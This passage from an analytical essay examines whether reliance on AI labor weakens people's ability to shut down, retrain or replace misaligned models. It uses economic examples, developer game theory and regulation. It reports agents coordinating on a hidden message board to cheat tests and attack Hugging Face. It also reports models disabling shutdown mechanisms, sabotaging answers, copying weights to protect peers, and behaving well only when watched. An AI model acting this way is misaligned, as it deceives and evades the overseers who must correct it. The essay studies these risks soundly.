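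| Anthropic's pauses | Anthropic | Nothing for the halted training and tests, though other AI work continued | Several weeks for the riskier training | Yes, and most of the training had resumed by September |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | GPT-5, and later its successors | Immediate in August 2025 | Not at first, but OpenAI retired it six months later |

In every case, the people who decided to withdraw a system did so, although OpenAI soon reversed its decision on GPT-4o. They accepted some losses, but most users could turn to other AI. The clearest exceptions to this were the Pentagon staff who went back to Excel and the training runs that stopped. Nobody had to run a large organization without any AI for months, so the cases don't show how large the losses from that would be or whether anyone would go through with it.

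Publicly reported withdrawals of AI systems are a biased sample. An organization that considers withdrawing a system and decides that doing so would be too disruptive will rarely announce this, and the system keeps running. The reported cases are therefore mostly ones in which the organization found the disruption tolerable. If dependence had already stopped some withdrawals, there might be very little public evidence of it.

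## Shutting down, retraining and replacing a model compared

In most of the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026, users moved their work to another AI. This points to a serious objection to the idea that dependence on AI labor weakens humans' bargaining position. An economy can depend on AI labor as a whole without any single model having leverage, because another model can do its work.

Suppose a company makes 125 units a month with AI and could make only 40 without it. If it could switch to a competing model the same day and still make 120, losing its present model would reduce its output by 5 units instead of 85. If the model gets nothing while idle and they split the gain from working together equally, the company keeps 122.5 units and the model gets 2.5. With no other model available, the company would keep only 82.5, even though it depends on AI just as heavily in both cases.

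A developer can reason the same way about its own models. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that a developer might refuse a new model's terms if the model is only slightly more capable than the best older model the developer trusts. Mohseni likewise finds that a supplier has leverage only if nobody can undercut it. The objection is sound wherever a good substitute is ready, so a model's leverage depends on how often one is available.

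### What each threat costs

| Threat | What users lose | How fast people can do it | What the AI stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | All the work the AI did, until people take over | At once, though recovery may take years | Its chance to act, though its stored weights may survive |
| Retraining | Often little, unless they rely on the behavior that changes | Slower, because the developer has to train and test the new version | Possibly its goals |
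| Replacement | The difference between the two models, plus the cost of switching | The same day if the substitute is ready, or months if it needs approval | Its work and influence, though its stored weights may survive |

Retraining a model can cause little disruption even when people depend on it too much to shut it down. The developer trains a copy while customers keep using the old version, then replaces the old version with the retrained one. Customers keep the same supplier, contract and software connections, and one round of training changes the model for all of them. Retraining takes time, so if the model is already dangerous, people still have to stop it or use something else in the meantime.

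For an AI that acts as if it pursues a goal, retraining may also be the worst of the three threats. A developer that shuts a model down and stores its weights could later run it again with the same goal. A retrained model may work against that goal. People who depend too heavily on a model to shut it down might therefore still have a strong and believable threat in retraining it.

A developer that can retrain a misaligned model cheaply will usually want to do so whether or not the model cooperates. Threatening to retrain the model therefore won't get it to cooperate unless the developer also offers something it could credibly withhold, such as a payment or a promise to keep the original weights.

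Retraining also requires the developer to know what to change and to check that the change worked. A model that hides its goals may learn to behave well only when it is being observed.

Customers notice retraining when they have built their work around a model's existing behavior. An insurer may have tested thousands of claims on one version and written instructions to suit it. A new, more cautious version might refuse some of those claims, and the insurer would have to repeat its tests. Fable 5's new safety filter had a similar effect on routine programming.

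The damage could be worse in models whose abilities developed around a messy mix of task-specific drives. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that giving such a model new incentives might make it worse at its work. Retraining carries the same risk, and if it ruins the abilities that made the model useful, the developer must again choose between replacing the model and shutting it down.

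### When the substitute has the same fault

Switching models achieves little if the new one has the fault that made people give up the old one. In the summer of 2026, a customer who left OpenAI because its agents had attacked Hugging Face would have found similar incidents at other developers. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes attacks by Claude models and a Meta model. It also describes an attack that Anthropic's Mythos 5 launched on a real target during British government safety tests. The article suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accidentally trained their models to get better at hacking. If so, the cause lies in methods that competing developers share.

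Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

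Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. The models good enough to serve as a backup for a leading model are therefore the most likely to repeat its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Applicants therefore had far less protection than the number of firms suggests, even though the firms chose among many models.

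These results don't prove that the models have a common defect. Some wrong answers tempt everybody, and a mistake in the answer key would make every good model look wrong in the same way. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models are too alike can change drastically depending on what researchers count as independent and which models and questions they include. Models that miss the same exam questions also don't necessarily pursue the same unintended goals.

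Even a modest shared source of faults can remove most of the benefit of having several suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of a fault serious enough to make its model unusable. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that all three models are unusable is 0.1%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a training method they all use, that chance is about 5%, and adding a fourth supplier barely lowers it.

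### Successors that the old model helped to make

A developer that distrusts a model may plan to replace it with a newer one. But if the old model wrote the training code, produced the training data or graded the results, it may have passed on its faults. In Redwood Research's scenario of March 2028, the safety team can't tell whether CoCo-Q or early versions of its successor, CoCo-R, are scheming. CoCo-Q does all the company's software engineering, so it would have helped to build CoCo-R.

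An AI grader can miss faults without planning to. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Some graders especially overrated models from their own company.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how hard it can be to avoid such a grader. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long records of what its agents did around the time of the Hugging Face attack. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They said this kind of investigation would have been impossible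 in six days without AI.

### Too few suppliers or too little time

If one supplier dominates the market, its competitors may lack the computing capacity to take over its work. Suppose every supplier can increase its output by a quarter at short notice. If there are five equal suppliers and one stops, the other four can do all the work. If a supplier with 60% of the market stops, the rest can raise their output only from 40% of the total to 50%, which leaves half the work undone.

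Dominance mainly gives leverage to the supplier as a company, which can charge its customers more. Its model gains leverage only if the company has no other adequate model of its own. A developer with several good models may have great power over its customers without having to make concessions to any one of those models.

People remain vulnerable during the months it takes to install a substitute. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move off Claude and could keep using it during that time, but people who have to stop a model at once must manage without it until the substitute is ready.

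The delay alone can change the terms of a deal. Suppose the company from the opening example makes 40 units a month until the substitute is ready and 120 afterwards. The table again compares five-year averages, and the model has to match what the company would get by leaving.

| Time to install the substitute | Company's monthly share | Model's monthly share |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 122.5 | 2.5 |
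| 6 months | 112 | 13 |
| 18 months | 96 | 29 |

The substitute is equally good in every row, but the present model gets more than ten times as much in the last row as in the first because approving and integrating the substitute takes longer.

### Could AI systems strike?

If all the models refused to work at once, people could not switch from one to another and would face something close to a shutdown of all AI labor. In June 2026 the investor Peter McCluskey considered how far AI systems could use their importance as workers in this way. Human employees did so in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to resign after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he soon returned.

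McCluskey thought AI systems would find it much harder to strike. If some copies of a model refused to work, the company could restore others from backups, and the strikers would have to win over the restored copies or depend on human supporters. Copies can do little to preserve their goals. He also saw no obvious way for many copies to read messages on a channel outside the company's control.

He thought a public campaign was closer to feasible. An AI might persuade well-known bloggers to spread its complaint that someone at the company had lied to it, and to call for a customer boycott. But he expected a single attempt would lead companies to train later models to be more subservient.

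Backups help the company less when more of the restored copies would also refuse. If each fresh copy independently refuses with probability p, the company needs on average 1 ÷ (1 − p) attempts to get one that works. That is two attempts if half refuse and 100 if 99% do. Restarting can therefore break a strike by a few unusual copies. If the refusal follows from the model's training, nearly every copy will refuse, and the company will need a different model or an older version.

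McCluskey later wrote that he had underestimated what AI systems could do, because agents at OpenAI had already been communicating undetected for a month when he made his argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agents used a hidden message board throughout May and June to exchange ideas for cheating on tests, and that staff did not notice for weeks.

OpenAI wiped one such board on July 6, and two days later a new group of agents had set up others. Over the next few days, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on the main one. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work and passed on notes as their time ran out, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Erasing the earlier agents' board did not stop later agents from organizing, which weakens the argument that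 a company can end a strike by starting again with fresh copies.

The agents coordinated a lot, but that doesn't show they could bargain. Bargaining requires a demand to someone who can grant it, something valuable to withhold, and a readiness to return to work once the other side agrees. The agents made no demands of OpenAI, and none tried to alert a human to what was happening. They were trying to pass a test that included many impossible tasks. An AI classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the automated scoring program and 21 in helping other agents. METR had little time to check this classification.

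The agents were also mistaken about their situation, and spent days trying to get around a check on their methods that OpenAI was not running. A few traded favors with one another, which is a kind of bargaining, but none did so with people. Nor were the agents withholding work. A strike would have to last through restarts and retraining, whereas the agents' activity dropped sharply after many of their runs ended on July 12.

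About 95% of the agents came from one research model and nearly all the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is weak evidence about whether models from competing companies would act together. OpenAI may also have encouraged the behavior by accident, since one researcher noted that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases. *Should AIs be encouraged to cooperate?* favors cooperation between AIs in nearly all situations, but not when people are checking whether one of the AIs is deceiving them. It adds that cooperation that depends on the situation would probably be harder to train.

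*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six developers, and all of them acted to protect another model without being told to. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms and tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. In some conditions they did so up to 99% of the time.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the earlier evidence of models resisting their own shutdown to prompt wording. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts did not mention protecting another model. Her results are a reason not to let one AI grade or switch off another without human checks. They are weaker evidence for strikes by AI systems, because one model can protect another without any agreement between them.

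In an experiment by Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, AI agents summarized repetitive documents under increasingly harsh conditions. Some complained about inequality and demanded collective bargaining rights, according to ThePrint. The models learned from a lot of human writing about work, so they could write such demands without being inclined to stop working.

Models that went on strike openly would run a large risk, because their refusal would show the developer which models to retrain. They could avoid this by quietly doing worse work, but then nobody would know there was a dispute to settle. It might also be unclear who could settle a dispute, because copies of one model can act as if they have different goals in different settings, and an agreement with one copy might not change what the others do.

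*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems with different goals could cooperate because they would arrive at the same ways of reasoning and could predict one another without talking. The argument concerns systems far more intelligent than people, so it gives little reason to expect a strike by less capable ones. Powerful parties with a common opponent also often fail to unite. For example, colonial powers fought each other over the same territory, and local peoples sometimes took sides.

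### Keeping other models ready

A company can reduce its dependence on one model by regularly giving some work to a second supplier. Its staff then know the other model, their software works with it, and any approvals are in place. Suppose AI adds 25 units a month to the company's output, and the company sends a tenth of the AI's work to a model that adds 20% less. The company then gives up half a unit a month, compared with 5 units for the human reserve in the earlier example. Outages and price increases also give companies an ordinary business reason to pay for a second supplier.

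That half unit doesn't include the cost of maintaining two sets of instructions and tests. Giving a second supplier access to confidential data also adds a place where the data could leak. And if a large supplier fails, all its customers will turn to the same alternatives at once, so a company may have to pay for reserved capacity.

Older models are another option, and storing their weights costs little. People have had longer to find their faults, and they may be too weak to do much harm. Customers could fall back on older Claude models when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But a stored model needs hardware and up-to-date software to run, and it is less independent of its successor than a competitor's model would be. It also falls further behind as newer models improve. If a company can make 115 units a month with the older model, going back to it means losing 10 units a month when the current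 model allows 125, but 45 when a later one allows 160.

A company can check whether a backup model shares its main model's faults by testing it on the cases the main model got wrong. Suppose the two models each fail 100 of 2,000 cases. If their failures were unrelated, the backup would fail about 5 of the 100 cases that the main model failed. If it fails 40 of them, it is a poor backup for that work, even if both models fail those cases only because they are hard.

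The most accurate backup may not be the best one, because accurate models share more errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. A company choosing for itself will probably pick the more accurate backup, and if most do the same, they will all be exposed to the same failures.

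Hidden goals are harder to test for than ordinary mistakes, because a model that behaves well whenever it expects monitoring will pass, and so will a backup model that does the same. People therefore need to write some of the tests and read some of the records themselves, which is slow and expensive at the scale AI systems now work. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days and could check only part of the AI's analysis by hand.

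## Who decides on a shutdown and who pays for it

In the earlier examples, humans were one party that weighed all the losses from a shutdown against all the harm it would prevent. In practice, a developer, a cloud provider, a customer or a government can each stop an AI system or part of its work. Each bears only some of the losses and gets only some of the benefit. A shutdown can therefore be worthwhile for people as a whole without being worthwhile for anyone who could order it.

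Suppose that stopping a system for a year would cost 60 units and prevent an expected 100 units of harm. Of that harm, 20 units would fall on the companies involved, 50 on other people in the same country and 30 on people abroad.

| Who can stop it | What they can stop | What they lose | Harm they avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every copy it controls | 25, in sales and its position against competitors | 5 |
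| Cloud provider | The copies on its computers | 5, in fees and contract claims | 1 |
| All customers together | Their own use | 30, in work the AI did for them | 14 |
| National government | Everything in the country | 60, the losses of all three | 70 |

The developer would lose five times as much as it gained from a shutdown, and the cloud provider and the customers would also lose overall. Only the government would gain more than it lost, because it counts the benefit to everyone in the country. But the costs would start in the first week, and nobody would see the disaster that was avoided. If officials counted the avoided harm at half its value because it might have come after they left office, they would weigh a benefit of 35 units against a cost of 60.

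A single customer has even less reason to stop using the system, because it gives up all its AI labor while the system keeps running for everyone else. The exception is when the harm stays with the customer. A hospital whose AI miscalculates drug doses gets most of the benefit of switching it off, so it doesn't need anyone else to make the decision. The split between those who lose the AI's labor and those who benefit from the shutdown matters most for harms that spread, such as attacks on other companies' computers.

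Courts could narrow the gap by making developers pay for the damage. If the developer had to pay for 30 more units of the harm, it would avoid 35 by stopping and lose only 25. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would do many times that much damage.

### Two developers who would both rather stop

Competition is another problem. Suppose two developers each earn 50 units a month while both train new models. If both stopped training and sold only their existing models, each would earn 40. If only one stopped, it would earn 25 and the other would earn 70. Each developer that keeps training also creates an expected loss of 10 units a month for itself and 10 for the other. The table shows one developer's monthly earnings after subtracting these expected losses.

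| | The other continues | The other halts |
|---|---|---|
| It continues | 30 | 60 |
| It halts | 15 | 40 |

Both developers would prefer a joint halt, which gives each of them 40 instead of 30, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. This also weakens each developer's threat to halt its own model. A model that refused a deal would have little reason to expect a halt, because its developer would get 15 by halting alone and 30 if both developers continued.

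A fine of more than 20 units a month for continuing to train would make halting the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did. They might also both halt without a fine if each could see whether the other was training. A developer that broke the agreement would gain 20 in the first month, but once the other resumed training too, both would get 10 a month less than under the halt, so the gain would be gone after two more months. This reasoning fails if a one-month lead could decide the race, as it might if AI greatly speeds up research.

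In July 2026, senior employees at several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Developers sometimes slow down alone. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier. Its smaller research runs continued, and customers are unlikely to leave over a short delay to a model they have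 never used. A long halt would be a harder test of whether a developer will act alone.

### Relying on AI investment and relying on AI's work

People can depend on AI financially without using it. A retired teacher's pension fund may own shares in chip makers, and an electrician may spend the year wiring a data center. Both could lose money if investors came to expect a long AI shutdown.

A ban on training new models would mainly hurt investment. Orders for chips and data centers would fall, but existing models would still answer calls and write code. An order to switch off existing models would also stop that work and take away the revenue that is supposed to pay for the investment.

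A government can repair some of the financial damage by supporting pensions and paying laid-off builders until they find other projects. But paying a pharmacy whose AI has stopped doesn't give it anyone who can check prescriptions fast enough.

In mid-2026 the United States relied much more visibly on AI investment than on work done by AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board found rapid growth in investment but shallow use at many firms, and no clear effect on productivity across the economy. If they are right, fear of a market crash could discourage a national shutdown years before most employers need AI to operate.

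A crash could do a lot of damage. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related companies have added roughly $27 trillion in market value since late 2022. Households spend more when their shares rise. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth just stopped growing in 2026, US growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower.

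*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) explains how losses could spread beyond shareholders. Technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centers, partly from funds that manage pensions and life insurance. The largest AI, cloud and chip companies also own parts of one another, so trouble at one can quickly spread to the rest. A cloud provider that cut off a developer might lose a customer and reduce the value of its investment in that developer.

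Ramzanali describes a crash that starts with disappointing profits. After such a crash, a shutdown would destroy less wealth, so the financial obstacle to it would be smaller. But companies might depend on the AI's work as much as before, because they would still be using the models.

### Why markets hardly reacted to the Fable suspension

Share prices barely moved when the US government's export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. *AI's TACO Trade*, an essay Free Systems published the following week, argues that investors expected President Trump to back down. "TACO" stands for "Trump Always Chickens Out," and investors who believe this buy shares when one of his decisions pushes prices down. Once enough investors believe it, prices may not fall at all.

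According to the essay, shares of Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon, which all do business with Anthropic, rose in the first full trading session after the order. A contract that tracked Anthropic's expected value fell only about 3.7%. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave Fable about a 58% chance of returning before July 1 and about a 74% chance of returning by July 10. By contrast, Nvidia's shares fell 16% in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that raised doubts about AI spending.

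The government did lift the controls on June 30, but this doesn't show why share prices held up. The essay says its explanation can't be proved. It notes that the whole market was rising that day on news of a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and that Anthropic's customers might have moved to OpenAI. Customers moving to OpenAI seems at least as likely an explanation as an expected reversal, because the order covered two new models from one company.

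The essay also argues that Trump could not risk slowing AI down because the economy depends on it. Two of its main numbers overstate that dependence.

The essay attributes 1.49 of the 1.6 percentage points of US growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 93%, to AI-related investment. The growth figure matches the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), but the bureau later raised it to 2.1%, and 1.49 points would be 71% of that. The larger problem is that the essay doesn't subtract imports. A server made abroad counts as American investment, but buying it adds nothing to what the United States produces. After subtracting imported computer equipment, Soto and colleagues estimated AI's contribution at 0.73 points, about 35% of growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Their estimate for the previous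 quarter was 0.14 points.

The essay also attributes 53% of the S&P 500's gains in 2025 to the largest AI and technology companies. But the original Goldman Sachs statement, which Edwards (2026) quotes in *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment*, was about the ten largest stocks in the index, regardless of industry.

Later figures still show a large role for AI. The Tribune, again citing Goldman Sachs, reported that technology accounted for 85% of a 10% rise in the S&P 500 during part of 2026. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes an upward revision to third-quarter growth partly to AI investment. But AI's contribution to growth doesn't measure how much a country would lose without it, since some of the workers and money would go elsewhere. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves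 Economy Vulnerable* argues that data centers are already drawing construction workers away from other projects.

If the essay is right about investors, a believable threat to shut down AI would lower share prices before anyone carried it out. Suppose a long halt would take $5 trillion off the stock market's value. The market would lose about $100 billion if investors thought a halt had a 2% chance of happening, and $2.5 trillion if they thought the chance was 50%, even though every system was still running. A president would therefore face the most pressure to back down once investors took the threat seriously.

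### The benefits of seeming too big to fail

A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels it has to rescue it. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual rescue. AI companies need the government's help with permits, power supplies and copyright, and politicians will hesitate to withdraw that help if they fear a stock market crash. Seeming too big to fail also reassures investors and foreign governments considering large deals with OpenAI. Once they sign, they have their own reasons to lobby for the company.

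The impression that the government would rescue a company helps the company most when nobody states it openly. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's investments. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, then said there would be no bailout, and critics began to read OpenAI's other proposals as requests for one.

Leicht gives three reasons to doubt that the government would rescue OpenAI. Governments usually save companies because of the jobs they provide or their strategic importance, as with American carmakers in 2009, but OpenAI employs few people. Other companies could use many of its chips and data centers if it failed. AI is also unpopular with voters, so a bailout would be too.

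These doubts are weaker when companies rely on AI's work as well as on investment in it. OpenAI may employ few people, but if thousands of employers ran their payrolls on its models, many more people's wages would depend on it. As with a dominant supplier, the leverage would belong mainly to the company rather than to its models, because a government could rescue the company and still withdraw a particular model.

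### What developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so Anthropic gave up the promise in the cases where it would lose the most by keeping it. Anthropic's pauses since then show that it is still willing to stop some work, but no outside party can hold it to the original pledge.

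In September OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Training would then stop unless the developer could justify continuing. The rule's effect depends on who judges the safety case, because a developer that approves its own still has the same reasons to continue.

On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Within nine hours, the four largest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei was not asking for a moratorium, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm also warns that courts could treat joint slowdowns as illegal agreements between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial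 protection.

Four subscribers to AI services sued within a week, Huamani reported. They argue that competitors cannot legally agree to slow down together, though they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The law may thus allow a developer to slow down alone, which leaves it with 15 in the earlier example, and forbid the agreement that would give both developers 40. Amodei had said that coordination would need a narrow government waiver. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The Trump administration has since dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination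 Amid Antitrust Debate*).

The White House accord of September 29 may provide some of that room, since its six signatories agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this agreement to meet could be the accord's most important part if it works as an antitrust waiver. The accord is voluntary, and its four main commitments cover internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments requires anyone to stop a system, though an auditor might find a reason to.

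### Rules that are harder to waive

People can make a shutdown threat more credible by agreeing beforehand on an event that will trigger the shutdown. As a small example, OpenAI requires staff to explain a likely security breach within 30 minutes or pause the activity. But OpenAI's managers wrote the rule and can suspend it. They can also decide that an event didn't count as a breach, which would attract less attention than suspending the rule.

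American banking law limits regulators' freedom to keep a failing bank open. In the 1980s regulators let many failing savings banks stay open, and their losses grew. Since 1991 the law has generally required regulators to put a bank into receivership within 90 days of its capital falling to a critical level. A regulator can choose another course only if it documents its reasons and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees. An AI rule could likewise require a company to get written approval from an outside body before restarting a system. That body should not depend on the company for fees or AI services, because a halt would then hurt it too. Legislators could still change the law.

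Another approach is to make companies prepare to leave a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires a firm to have a documented, sufficiently tested and regularly reviewed exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. The requirement would normally cover an AI model that a bank uses over the internet to approve payments.

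But the exit plan doesn't have to prepare the bank to work without AI. Article 28 lets a firm move the service to another provider or bring it in-house, so a bank could comply by arranging to use a competing model. Article 30 also requires contracts for these important services to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. These arrangements make sense when a supplier raises its prices or slowly goes out of business, but they are much less useful if its model becomes dangerous and must be shut down immediately, or if competing models have the same fault.

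A bank's managers can weaken the duty by writing an unrealistic plan, and a supervisor can weaken it by accepting one. Article 42 allows supervisors, as a last resort, to make financial firms suspend a critical supplier's service, but they have to consider whether the suspension would endanger the firm's operations. This protects the bank's customers, but it also gives a more dependent bank a better argument for an exception. A stronger rule would require banks to practice running their essential services for a day without AI from any supplier.

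Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. A stop button is of little use to an organization that can't cope without the system. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. Developers would also have had to consider, where appropriate, whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

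Joint commitments deal with the competition between developers, but any member under enough pressure can leave. A government can also let its own companies break the agreement by not enforcing it. Amodei now wants a federal law that imposes safety duties on every developer and lets a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. That would stop American companies from opting out, but it wouldn't bind their foreign competitors.

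An international agreement would probably include a right to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a government could easily describe an economic crisis that way. A notice period still helps. In the two-developer example, a developer gains by breaking the agreement only because the other takes a month to respond. If a developer had to announce a month ahead that it would resume training, the other could resume on the same day. Both would then get 30 instead of 40, so neither would gain by leaving. This works only if inspectors can detect a developer that resumes in secret.

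## What dependence does to a deal when each side needs the other

Even if people come to rely on AI labor, AI systems still rely on people to make chips, run power stations, replace broken servers and repair the cooling in data centers. They also rely on institutions that people run, such as the banks that pay a data center's suppliers and the authorities that let it operate. Without this support, an AI system could keep running on its existing machines for a while, but it couldn't replace them as they wore out.

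According to Mohseni, AI's need for people would end only when AI could do all the work that people do and robots ran the whole supply chain for computing. Neither has happened yet. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, AI may go on needing them indefinitely.

### A model of mutual need

Mohseni uses a model to examine when this need is enough to keep people better off than they were before AI. The model treats humanity as one party and all the AI systems in use as the other, so it describes the whole relationship rather than one developer's deal with one AI model. The two parties divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest.

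| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | How productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI | 5 |
| x_h | The share humans need to be as well off as before AI | 0.2 |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human workers and institutions going | 0.1 |
| θ | The AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without humans | 0.7 or 0.9 |
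| γ | The loss humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its greatest possible output | 0 or 0.15 |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails | 0.1 or 0.5 |

The human payoff is

1 − e^(−s × x)

Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. If AI makes the resources humans hold five times as productive, a fifth of the resources gives them the same payoff, so x_h is 0.2.

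Suppose the AI cares nothing about humans. If bargaining fails, it gets θ − γ of its greatest possible output. If it gives humans a large enough share to keep them working, it gets 1 − x. It therefore agrees only if x is less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans do better than before AI only if x is more than x_h. A share that satisfies both can exist only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The share that keeps humans working must be below the same limit, but in this example that share is smaller than x_h, so it makes no difference.

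| AI's independence (θ) | Loss humans can impose (γ) | Limit on what the AI would give | Can humans get more than 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |

Exchange alone can keep people better off than before AI in the first row, but in the last row they must also be able to impose a loss on the AI. If humans got a share of 0.22, the AI would keep 0.78 of its greatest output. That is more than the 0.75 it would get if bargaining failed, but less than the 0.9 it could produce in a world without people. The AI would accept the agreement and still have a reason to weaken the humans who enforce it. Mohseni therefore doesn't count such a relationship as mutualism, which has to benefit both sides.

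The power to shut down AI systems contributes to γ only if people would use it. If dependence made a shutdown so damaging that γ fell from 0.15 to 0.05, the limit in the last row would fall to 0.15, and humans could no longer get the 0.2 they need.

The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition. If an AI became ten times as productive, its output would rise tenfold both with human help and alone, so the fraction it gained from people would stay the same. Capability matters only through its effect on the other quantities. Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI needs people less, and that the losses people can impose become small compared with what the AI produces. Mohseni uses the model to work out what follows from these assumptions, but doesn't prove the assumptions themselves.

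Growth has the opposite effect. If s rose to 10, humans would need only a tenth of the resources, and exchange could be enough until the AI's independence reached 0.9. At full independence, exchange could never be enough, because an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them loses from every unit it gives them.

### How a worse fallback lowers the human share

The parties may not agree on a good outcome even when one is possible. Mohseni models their agreement with the Nash bargaining solution, weighted by bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience and speed. When the AI has nearly all of that power, humans get either what they would have had without an agreement or just enough to keep them working, whichever is more.

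The table applies Mohseni's formula with θ at 0.7, γ at 0 and the AI's capability unchanged. The human payoff before AI was 0.63.

| Humans' loss if bargaining fails (δ) | Payoff with equal bargaining power | Payoff when the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Against a strong bargainer, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the human payoff from 0.57 to 0.39. With equal bargaining power, humans are better off than before AI when δ is 0.1 but worse off when it is 0.5. Yet in every row, some available agreement would have left both sides above their starting points.

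The values in the right-hand column stop falling at 0.39 because the AI still needs human workers and has to keep them able to work. If the AI's independence rose above 0.9, it would do better alone. Humans whose payoff without an agreement had fallen by half would then get 0.32.

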